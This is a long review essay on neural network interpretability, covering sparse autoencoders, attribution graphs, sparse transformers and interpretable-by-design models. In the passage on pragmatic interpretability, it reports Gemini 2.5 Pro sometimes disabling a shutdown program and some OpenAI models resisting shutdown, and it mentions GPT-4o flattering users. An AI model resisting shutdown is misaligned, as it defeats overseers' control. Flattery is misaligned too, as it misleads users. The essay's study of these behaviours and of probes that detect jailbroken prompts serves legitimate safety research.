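Mathematical results do not rule out useful explanations of networks that weren't designed to be explained. How many such explanations exist depends on what training produces, which researchers can learn only by analyzing trained networks. Researchers first asked which parts of an input affect a network's answer. Many now try to work out what a network represents internally and how it computes each representation from the previous one.

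### Heatmaps and the random-network test

Heatmaps, or saliency maps, were an early way to explain image classifiers. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how strongly a slight change would affect the score of the chosen label. Guided Backpropagation is similar but sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the layers, which gives a cleaner picture. Researchers often judged these methods by eye, because nobody knew what a correct heatmap would look like.

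In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found a way to test a heatmap without knowing what a correct one would look like. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew the heatmap again. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains that learning should change. The maps changed for simple gradients and for Grad-CAM, which works from one of the network's last layers, but barely changed for Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation's maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without using the network.

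Looking at the pictures could also mislead people about other methods. Maps from one method, integrated gradients, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several layers. But they no longer matched the original maps in which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) replied that some of these results came from the choice of images. If a picture contains only one centred object, a good heatmap will highlight that object, and a random network's heatmap may highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld built pictures from two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only one of them. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. They agreed that a heatmap is useless for debugging if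 it doesn't depend on the model, but argued that passing the test isn't enough to show which method is better.

Grote complained that a heatmap shows where the network is sensitive but not what it detected there, and no test can remove that limit. To learn what the network detected, researchers had to look inside it. They kept using a random network as a control, as Adebayo and colleagues had, and this control has raised problems for the newer methods too.

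### More features than neurons

One way to explain a trained network is to find out what each neuron responds to. Some neurons in image classifiers respond reliably to one thing, such as a curve, but many others are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A single label for such a neuron would be wrong or too vague to use.

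*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. It uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, and assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. With two neurons, the activations are a point on a page and each feature is an arrow on it. Only two arrows can be at right angles to each other, so a network that stores more than two features in two neurons must let the arrows overlap a little. This is called *superposition*.

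To show that networks can store more features than they have dimensions, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

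Superposition helps only if features are rarely active at the same time. Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, reading along its arrow gives 1, reading along either neighbour gives 0.31, and reading along either of the two far arrows gives −0.81. The network can subtract a constant to remove the 0.31 and then set negative results to zero, so only the first feature remains. If the first and third features are both active at a strength of 1, reading along either of their arrows gives 0.19, but reading along the arrow of the second feature, which is inactive, gives 0.62. The network would then pick out the wrong feature.

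Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, and most things a language model represents are absent from most texts. Superposition therefore plausibly explains why neurons in language models are so hard to label. Elhage and colleagues cautioned, however, that it was very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

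### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, researchers need to find the directions, and the neurons won't tell them where to look. A sparse autoencoder tries to find them by learning a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give its standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

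x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model. The first line multiplies x by a table of weights, W_enc, adds constants, and uses ReLU to set negative results to zero. The result, z, lists the strength of each feature, and most of these strengths should be zero. The second line uses z to compute x̂, an estimate of x. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant.

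Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them.

Suppose x is (3, 4.1), λ is 0.1 and the constants are zero. The autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild x perfectly by using the first direction at strength 3 and the second at strength 4.1, for a loss of 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71. Or it could use the third direction alone at strength 5. That gives (3, 4), which is slightly off, but the loss is only 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51, so training favours the single feature despite the error.

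Gao and colleagues preferred a version called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest features. They trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Once an autoencoder is trained, researchers label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. They usually have a language model write the labels, because there are too many features to label by hand.

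These labels can be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored high on an automatic test because the word appears whenever the feature is active. The word also appears in many texts where the feature is inactive, but those had little effect on the score.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The difference between x and x̂ is the part of the activations that the features don't describe. To see how much that part matters, researchers can replace x with x̂, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts text.

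Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with sixteen million features to reconstruct GPT-4's activations. The features left out enough that GPT-4, when run on the reconstruction, predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of the computing power. By another common measure, the autoencoder preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. That measure defines zero as the model's performance with the activations deleted, which is so bad that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

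*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) reports that larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones left unexplained, so the unexplained part is not just noise. A safety inspector who reads only the labelled features can't tell whether what she is looking for is in the remainder.

A low reconstruction error would not show that an autoencoder has explained the network either. As Gao and colleagues point out, an autoencoder with unlimited features could assign a separate one to every possible list of activations. It would then reconstruct every list perfectly.

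### Testing the features on a real task

Since nobody knows a language model's true features, one sensible test of the features an autoencoder finds is whether they help with a practical task. In work Google DeepMind released in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, which adds up weighted activations and learns the weights from labelled examples.

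The researchers expected the features to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that can use every activation might rely on accidental patterns in the training data, whereas a few meaningful features should capture the concept being detected. They tested both methods on prompts from different datasets that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) absent from the training examples. They also included innocent requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous question.

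The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on similar prompts, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given only the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder also did worse on the new prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent.

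This is good evidence because the researchers had put a lot of work into the method and chose a task on which they thought it had an advantage, but it covers only one task. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to find a concept of harmful intent or the model has no single concept of it. They also doubted that a model has one true set of concepts, and they decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

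The researchers also used the features to discover that harmful and harmless prompts in their training data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected this before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have learned to detect brackets. But simpler tools might have revealed the same problem. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results without autoencoders when they looked for misleading patterns and poor-quality data.

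### Features in random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the old heatmap test to autoencoders. The researchers took language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on the activations. Another language model then described each feature, and the researchers checked whether a model could use the description to tell where the feature was active.

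In many cases, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The score did measure something, because it fell almost to the level of guessing when the researchers fed the model noise instead of words. The random networks may have done as well because text already has the structure that autoencoders look for. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network may pass that pattern along without adding anything.

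However, the two sets of features differed. Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against the features. If a developer reports that 90% of her features have accurate labels, that alone doesn't show that any of them reflect what the model learned.

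Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The activations combined 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

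That last result is the most worrying for safety, since the behaviour people fear most in a model is usually rare. But artificial activations may be harder or easier to break down into features than real ones. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and another type recovered three out of 3,200, so the outcome depends heavily on the details of the test.

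Researchers working with real language models compared normal autoencoders with versions in which some parts were restricted to random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for targeted changes to the model's behaviour. One of these versions was less random than it sounds, because its directions could move some way from their starting points during training. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can stay fairly close to a random start and still turn a good part of the way towards something useful. Even so, passing the standard tests means little if partly random autoencoders score about as well as normal ones.

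### Features that change between training runs

The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its seed, the number that determines the random values training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta. Only 30% of the features appeared with every seed, whereas one would expect different seeds to produce the same features if those features belonged to the model. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than TopK, the type that had done best at recovering artificial features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that people should treat the features as one useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a list of what the model uses.

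The features that recur seem to be the more important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones have little effect individually, and most respond to rare details of wording. As groups, they are less arbitrary than they look, because two autoencoders can identify the same small region of the activations but divide it into different features.

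How many features recur also depends on the model. In image models, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compared five autoencoders trained with different seeds. It sampled 128 features from each and checked whether they carried over to the other four. In three different settings, 50, 211 and 368 of the 640 features carried over to all four (8% to 58%). An auditor can at least train several autoencoders and rely mainly on the features they share. This is a practical answer to the proofs that several explanations can fit the same network, though it takes several times as much computation and would discard rare features that only one run found.

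In *Position*, a paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the good and bad results by arguing that autoencoders are poor tools for acting on concepts people already have in mind, but powerful ones for discovering concepts nobody has thought of. This fits the evidence fairly well. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already suspect what to look for. The pneumonia researchers worried about patterns they had not thought of. A probe could not have helped them find those, but an autoencoder might have, if the patterns were common enough for it to learn.

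Google DeepMind gives an example of such a discovery. Researchers studying why language models make things up came across features that seemed to indicate whether the model had learned facts about the person or thing in a question. Strengthening or weakening these features could make the model invent an answer when it had not learned the facts, or claim ignorance when it had. The behaviour changed as predicted, which is much better evidence than a convincing label for a feature.

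### Tracing one answer with an attribution graph

A list of active features shows what a model represents at some moment but not how it produced its answer. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two papers on a method for tracing this, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues). The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced a single answer.

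The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, while a transcoder imitates a step of the model's computation by using the activations that enter a layer to predict what that layer and later ones will add. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time, the transcoder had 30 million features.

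They then run the model on a single prompt. The transcoder's imitation is imperfect, so they add the missing amount at each step as an unexplained error, which makes the outputs match the model's exactly. They also record the model's attention to each earlier word and hold it fixed, so the input to any feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, words and errors. If a feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2. The graph shows these contributions as arrows, and a program removes the ones that hardly affect the answer.

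One prompt was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could produce the answer, Austin, by first working out that Dallas is in Texas or by using a memorised association between the two cities. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital city. Together, these led to features for saying "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to the answer, so the model seems to have used both step-by-step reasoning and a shortcut.

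An arrow in the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the transcoder might reach the same answer in another way. To test it, the researchers changed the original model's activations, suppressing the features for Texas and adding features for California taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that a representation of the state helps determine the answer.

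The graph shows that information moved from one word to another but not why the model paid attention to the first word, because the method holds attention fixed. The researchers grouped and labeled related features by hand. Without the added errors, a version of a model that ran on transcoder features gave the same most likely next word as the original in only about half of cases.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful cases capture only a small part of what the model does. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the figure may not hold for the prompts a hospital or a regulator cares about. It is still unusually useful, because interpretability researchers tend to present their successes without reporting how often the method failed.

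### Turning activations into prose

A model's explanation of how it got an answer can be wrong, so asking the model is not a reliable substitute for tracing its computation, even though it would be much easier. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and the graph showed one route that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model gave the plausible but inaccurate explanation that it had added the ones and carried the 1, as children learn to do at school.

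In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published work on representations that a model can put into words. If people could identify those representations reliably, they would know when to take a model's reports about itself seriously. They would still need other methods for what the model can't report, and the addition example suggests that this includes important steps, such as the rough estimate.

Natural language autoencoders compress a network's activations and then try to rebuild them, as sparse autoencoders do, but the compressed form is a passage of text instead of a list of features. Anyone can read the text, and it can express relations that a list can't, such as who is deceiving whom.

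A description may contain things that are not in the activations. Suppose a model is reading about a French pub and is described as thinking about a pub in Lyon. If the city's name makes little difference to the rebuilt activations, training will do little to remove it. Even a false description can help to rebuild the activations if it distinguishes them from others, much as a nickname can identify a person without describing him. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises this objection.

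Invented details in a fluent description of a model's activations are harder to notice than a bad feature label. Investigators can treat the description as a hypothesis and test it, for instance by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies. They should be more careful when the description confirms what they already suspected.

### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

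These results have divided the field over what to aim for. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering networks in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team argues that researchers should choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. It says it spent much of 2024 reducing autoencoders' reconstruction error without knowing how low the error needed to be, and learned far more once it tried to use the autoencoders for something.

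In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a computer's shutdown program after learning that the computer would shut down before it had finished solving a set of maths problems. The researchers found that the model was confused about which of two instructions took priority, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. They found this by reading its chain of thought, and needed no autoencoder, transcoder or access to the activations. When they told the model that shutting down came first, it always complied.

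The example supports trying easy methods first, but they have limits. The explanation depended on a readable chain of thought. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. It could only speculate about why, because it had no access to those models' internals.

Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's autoencoder, replied within days that the ambitious goal is still worth pursuing. He compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning when models change.

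Gao's best evidence is that explanations of small behaviours have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers needed a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a small language model chooses a name to complete a sentence. Gao says his group can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. His group got this result by training special models with few connections, so it is better evidence about building understandable models than about explaining existing ones. He admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He thinks this gives the field a clear way to measure progress, but a pessimist could fairly take it as a sign that current methods are inadequate.

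His debugger comparison also has a problem. A programmer can usually trust that the rest of the program does what its code specifies, but to be sure that a circuit fully explains why a network did something, researchers have to rule out a contribution from everything they left out. Self-repair makes this harder. When someone disables a component, other parts of the network compensate, so the component can seem unimportant when it isn't.

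Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, considers it misguided. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Hiscott compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking individual molecules. They argue that nobody should expect to compress terabytes of weights into a paragraph, and that any summary would omit the unusual cases where the risks often lie. They prefer to work from the top down, finding broad patterns of network activity that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening those patterns.

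Their most persuasive evidence is the field's record. They list neuron visualisations, heatmaps and autoencoders as methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. They also describe a 2023 project in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one specific task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those parts explained the model's behaviour less well.

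The conclusion that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" goes too far. The features for known and unknown people, and the swap from Texas to California, are small findings, but they led to correct predictions. The argument about compression is a reason to doubt that researchers can understand a large model completely, which few people now expect, but it doesn't rule out answering a particular question about one. Top-down methods can also fail in unusual cases, because a direction that usually represents honesty may not do so in the situation where someone needs it.

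In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the linguist Christopher Potts answers the sceptics more generally. He argues that networks ought to be easier to understand than living things because they are deterministic and people built them, and biologists have not given up. Researchers do have excellent access to networks, but a lack of physical access was never the main obstacle. His stronger evidence is a list of improvements that came from studying how networks work. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier, and later work on how transformers keep track of word order helped these models handle much longer texts.

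Potts concedes that he has no success story for interpretability in safety. In 2025, a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. Later in 2025, Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. This may be closer to the success he was looking for, although it did not require a detailed account of the model.

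Much of the disagreement depends on an unanswered empirical question about whether dangerous behaviour comes from the parts of a network that researchers can explain. Google DeepMind suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which determines the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Almost all the successes so far concern the clear structure. If dangerous behaviour also depends on that structure, researchers could learn what they need without explaining the rest. But if a model's worst behaviour comes from a rule that only matters in unusual circumstances, current methods are likely to miss it, because autoencoders fail to recover this kind of rule and attribution graphs leave it in the error term.

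## Can models be built to be understood without losing their abilities?

Researchers who explain a network after training have to work with whatever structure training produced. Developers could avoid some of this difficulty by training models that people can understand from the start. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should do so wherever a decision could seriously harm someone. She also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate.

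### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases misleads people in the other 10%, and they usually can't tell which cases those are.

Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so race could appear in the formula even if COMPAS never uses it.

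She has practical objections too. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain a mistake. COMPAS scores also don't account for how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the scores leave it out. They could see this if the model were public and readable.

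As an alternative, she offers a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, the model was about as accurate as COMPAS.

A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is very hard in general, but CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data.

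We can learn little about deep learning from the comparison with COMPAS. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin herself thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand the model if the company published it. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, but a neural network is hard to understand even after its developer publishes every weight.

Her own work on New York's electrical grid is more relevant. On a fixed set of data, the methods she tried differed in performance by at most 1%. But readable models helped the researchers find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved predictions much more than changing the method did. Comparing the accuracy of models on fixed data would not measure this benefit.

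Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. A limited amount of data usually can't single out one best model, so many different models come close to the highest accuracy. She calls this group of models the Rashomon set and suspects that it is often large and varied enough to include one that people can read. This makes a readable model worth looking for, but doesn't guarantee finding one. The argument also depends on how much accuracy people will give up, because accepting lower accuracy adds more models to the set.

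### What happens on tables of data

Most of the evidence concerns tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a meaningful quantity such as age or income. The interpretable models that compete best with opaque ones on this data are often additive models, like the one that exposed the asthma pattern in pneumonia patients. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable models, focusing on additive ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of that comparison as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. Most of Kruschel's team had earlier compared five kinds of additive model with six traditional methods, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that they found no strict trade-off in that study either.

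Other comparisons find that interpretable models perform worse. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, so the black box correctly ranked about 17 more pairs of cases in every 1,000. Whether that difference matters depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake are.

Performance can drop much more if developers choose an unsuitable readable model. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several methods on seven datasets, using a score that runs from 0 to 1. On one dataset, the best black box scored 0.638, a decision tree 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224. XNNTab, a neural network that its developers class as fully interpretable, scored 0.634. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models do worse when the answer depends on complicated combinations of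 characteristics.

Developers have to try several readable methods before concluding that none is good enough. Billa and colleagues tested 16 such methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which would perform best. Methods that search for especially small models took much longer to train.

Some of these models are harder to read than their names suggest. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the predictions of models that researchers usually consider interpretable. People made more mistakes as the number of operations increased. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that additive models with terms for pairs of characteristics often learn shapes too jagged to check against expert knowledge. He restricted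 each of these terms to one smooth hump. On six datasets, the restricted models were about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as the more complicated ones.

For tables of data, people can often have a readable model with little or no loss of accuracy. This is harder with images and language, because a single pixel or word doesn't have a fixed meaning the way a table's column does. A rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a doctor, and a tumour can appear anywhere in the picture. A word such as "bank" can help or mislead a model depending on the words around it. A model has to learn useful features from images or text before it can apply simple rules to those features, and this learning makes networks hard to read.

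Grote distinguishes two ways of building interpretable models. *Strong* interpretability by design means using a simple model throughout, like the three rules for predicting arrests. *Moderate* interpretability by design combines deep learning with some readable parts, as concept bottleneck models do. Grote doubts that the strong version is feasible in medicine, where many tasks involve images, but he thinks the moderate version is promising.

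### Networks that compare images with examples

Rudin agrees that a short list of rules about pixels would make no sense. She suggests starting from how experts explain such judgements to each other, often by pointing at part of an image and saying what it resembles. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces a prototype network that works similarly. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head and wing bars look like those in its training images of that species.

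An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 squares, with a list of numbers for each square. A prototype is another list of the same length. The network calculates the distance between the prototype and each square's list, and a smaller distance means a closer resemblance. It then multiplies the best resemblance to each prototype by a weight and adds up the results for each species. If a bird scores 4 for a sparrow's head and 3 for its wing bars, and both weights are 1, the total for that sparrow is 7. The network predicts the species with the highest total.

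During training, a program moves each prototype to the nearest patch of a real training image, so that people can look at it. The network learns useful parts from the species names alone, so no one has to label heads or wings. Chen and colleagues report that their networks were comparable in accuracy to the ordinary networks they started from. Several prototype networks combined were about as accurate as some of the best image classifiers of the time.

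The resemblance scores determine the answer, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. But people may misunderstand what the scores measure. Someone who sees two birds' heads side by side may assume that they match in shape. The network only compares two lists of numbers, which may be close because of colour or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a post-hoc explanation of each prototype after training, even though the network was meant to be understandable without one.

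The network may not be comparing the parts it appears to compare. To show where a match occurred, a program stretches the 7-by-7 grid over the picture and highlights the matching square. But each square's numbers can depend on pixels far outside it, because every layer of the network mixes information from neighbouring areas. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) found that existing prototype networks respond to the whole image, contrary to what their heatmaps show. A radiologist might think that the network had matched a tumour when it had partly matched the edge of the scan. Carmichael and colleagues addressed this by limiting how much of the picture each square can depend on.

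Prototypes can also be less informative than a person's explanation. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) say in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that prototypes usually focus on repetitive and redundant concepts. For example, four pictures of almost the same patch of feathers may provide no more evidence than one picture would.

In Grote's terms, these networks are only moderately interpretable. People can follow the final sum and the comparison with the examples, but the layers that turn a picture into numbers are as hard to understand as those of any other image classifier.

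### Training a language model with few connections

OpenAI built weight-sparse transformers to make every layer of a language model easier to read. Leo Gao cited these models, which have few connections, when he defended the goal of full understanding. In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron receives many signals and sends its own to many places. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights to zero.

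Training starts with an ordinary network. After each adjustment of the weights, a program keeps the largest weights in each table, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If it could keep half of a table containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.05 and 0.02, it would keep 0.9 and −0.7. The share kept falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. A weight can return if a later adjustment makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

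The researchers trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They counted individual neurons and similar small units as nodes, and nonzero weights between them as edges. A program learned an on-off switch for each node, with a penalty for every node it left on. It fixed each switched-off node at its average activation over the training data.

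Gao and colleagues found that the model could still do a task when they fixed everything outside the task's circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they fixed only the circuit. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

### How one circuit closes a quotation

One task is to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The model therefore has to store which kind was used. Its circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges, few enough to draw on a whiteboard.

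The first layer computes two numbers for each token. One, the detector, is positive for an opening quotation mark of either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

In a later layer, attention carries this information to the end of the text. Attention compares a number at the current token (the query) with a number at each earlier token (the key). Each earlier token also has a third number, its value, and the better the query and key match, the more of that value the model copies to the current token. In this circuit, the detector supplies the key, so the model attends to the opening quotation mark. The value is the number for the mark's type. If that is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the model copies roughly that number to the last token. The remaining weights turn a positive number into a double closing mark and a negative number into a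 single one.

This explains the task more fully than the attribution graph for Dallas and Austin did, because it also shows why the model attends to the right token. But the explanation covers only this task. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues also found that some, but not all, of the nodes keep the same meaning across the whole training data.

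Understanding a second circuit helped the researchers predict one of the model's errors. The circuit decides whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The researchers reasoned that a long enough list would make the model omit the second closing bracket, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

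These are some of the simplest cases. The researchers interpreted circuits for three tasks by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even so, six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the description leaves out other components that have 1,217 more connections.

### What sparsity costs, and what outsiders found

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of comparable ability. Modern chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the zeros scattered through a sparse model prevent this. On one widely used chip, the circuits that multiply such blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the chip's other circuits can do about 60 trillion.

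Making a model sparser without changing its size also makes it worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to interpret, so size can make up for some of the loss. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), another group trained models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in mathematical proofs. Even the sparsest kept 10% of their weights, or roughly 42 million.

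Gao and colleagues say their method is unlikely ever to produce a leading model. They hope to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to learn from them what to look for in stronger ones. They also trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its activations into those of an ordinary model. When they changed how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark and translated that change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change had a weaker effect in a second task, so the result is still preliminary.

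Outside researchers have confirmed part of OpenAI's claim and disputed another part. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people can understand single weights without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted".

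They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. If removing the weight increases the model's error by 0.010, and restoring it in those places reduces the increase to 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75%, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. A rule that applied to over half of all tokens did not count.

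| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
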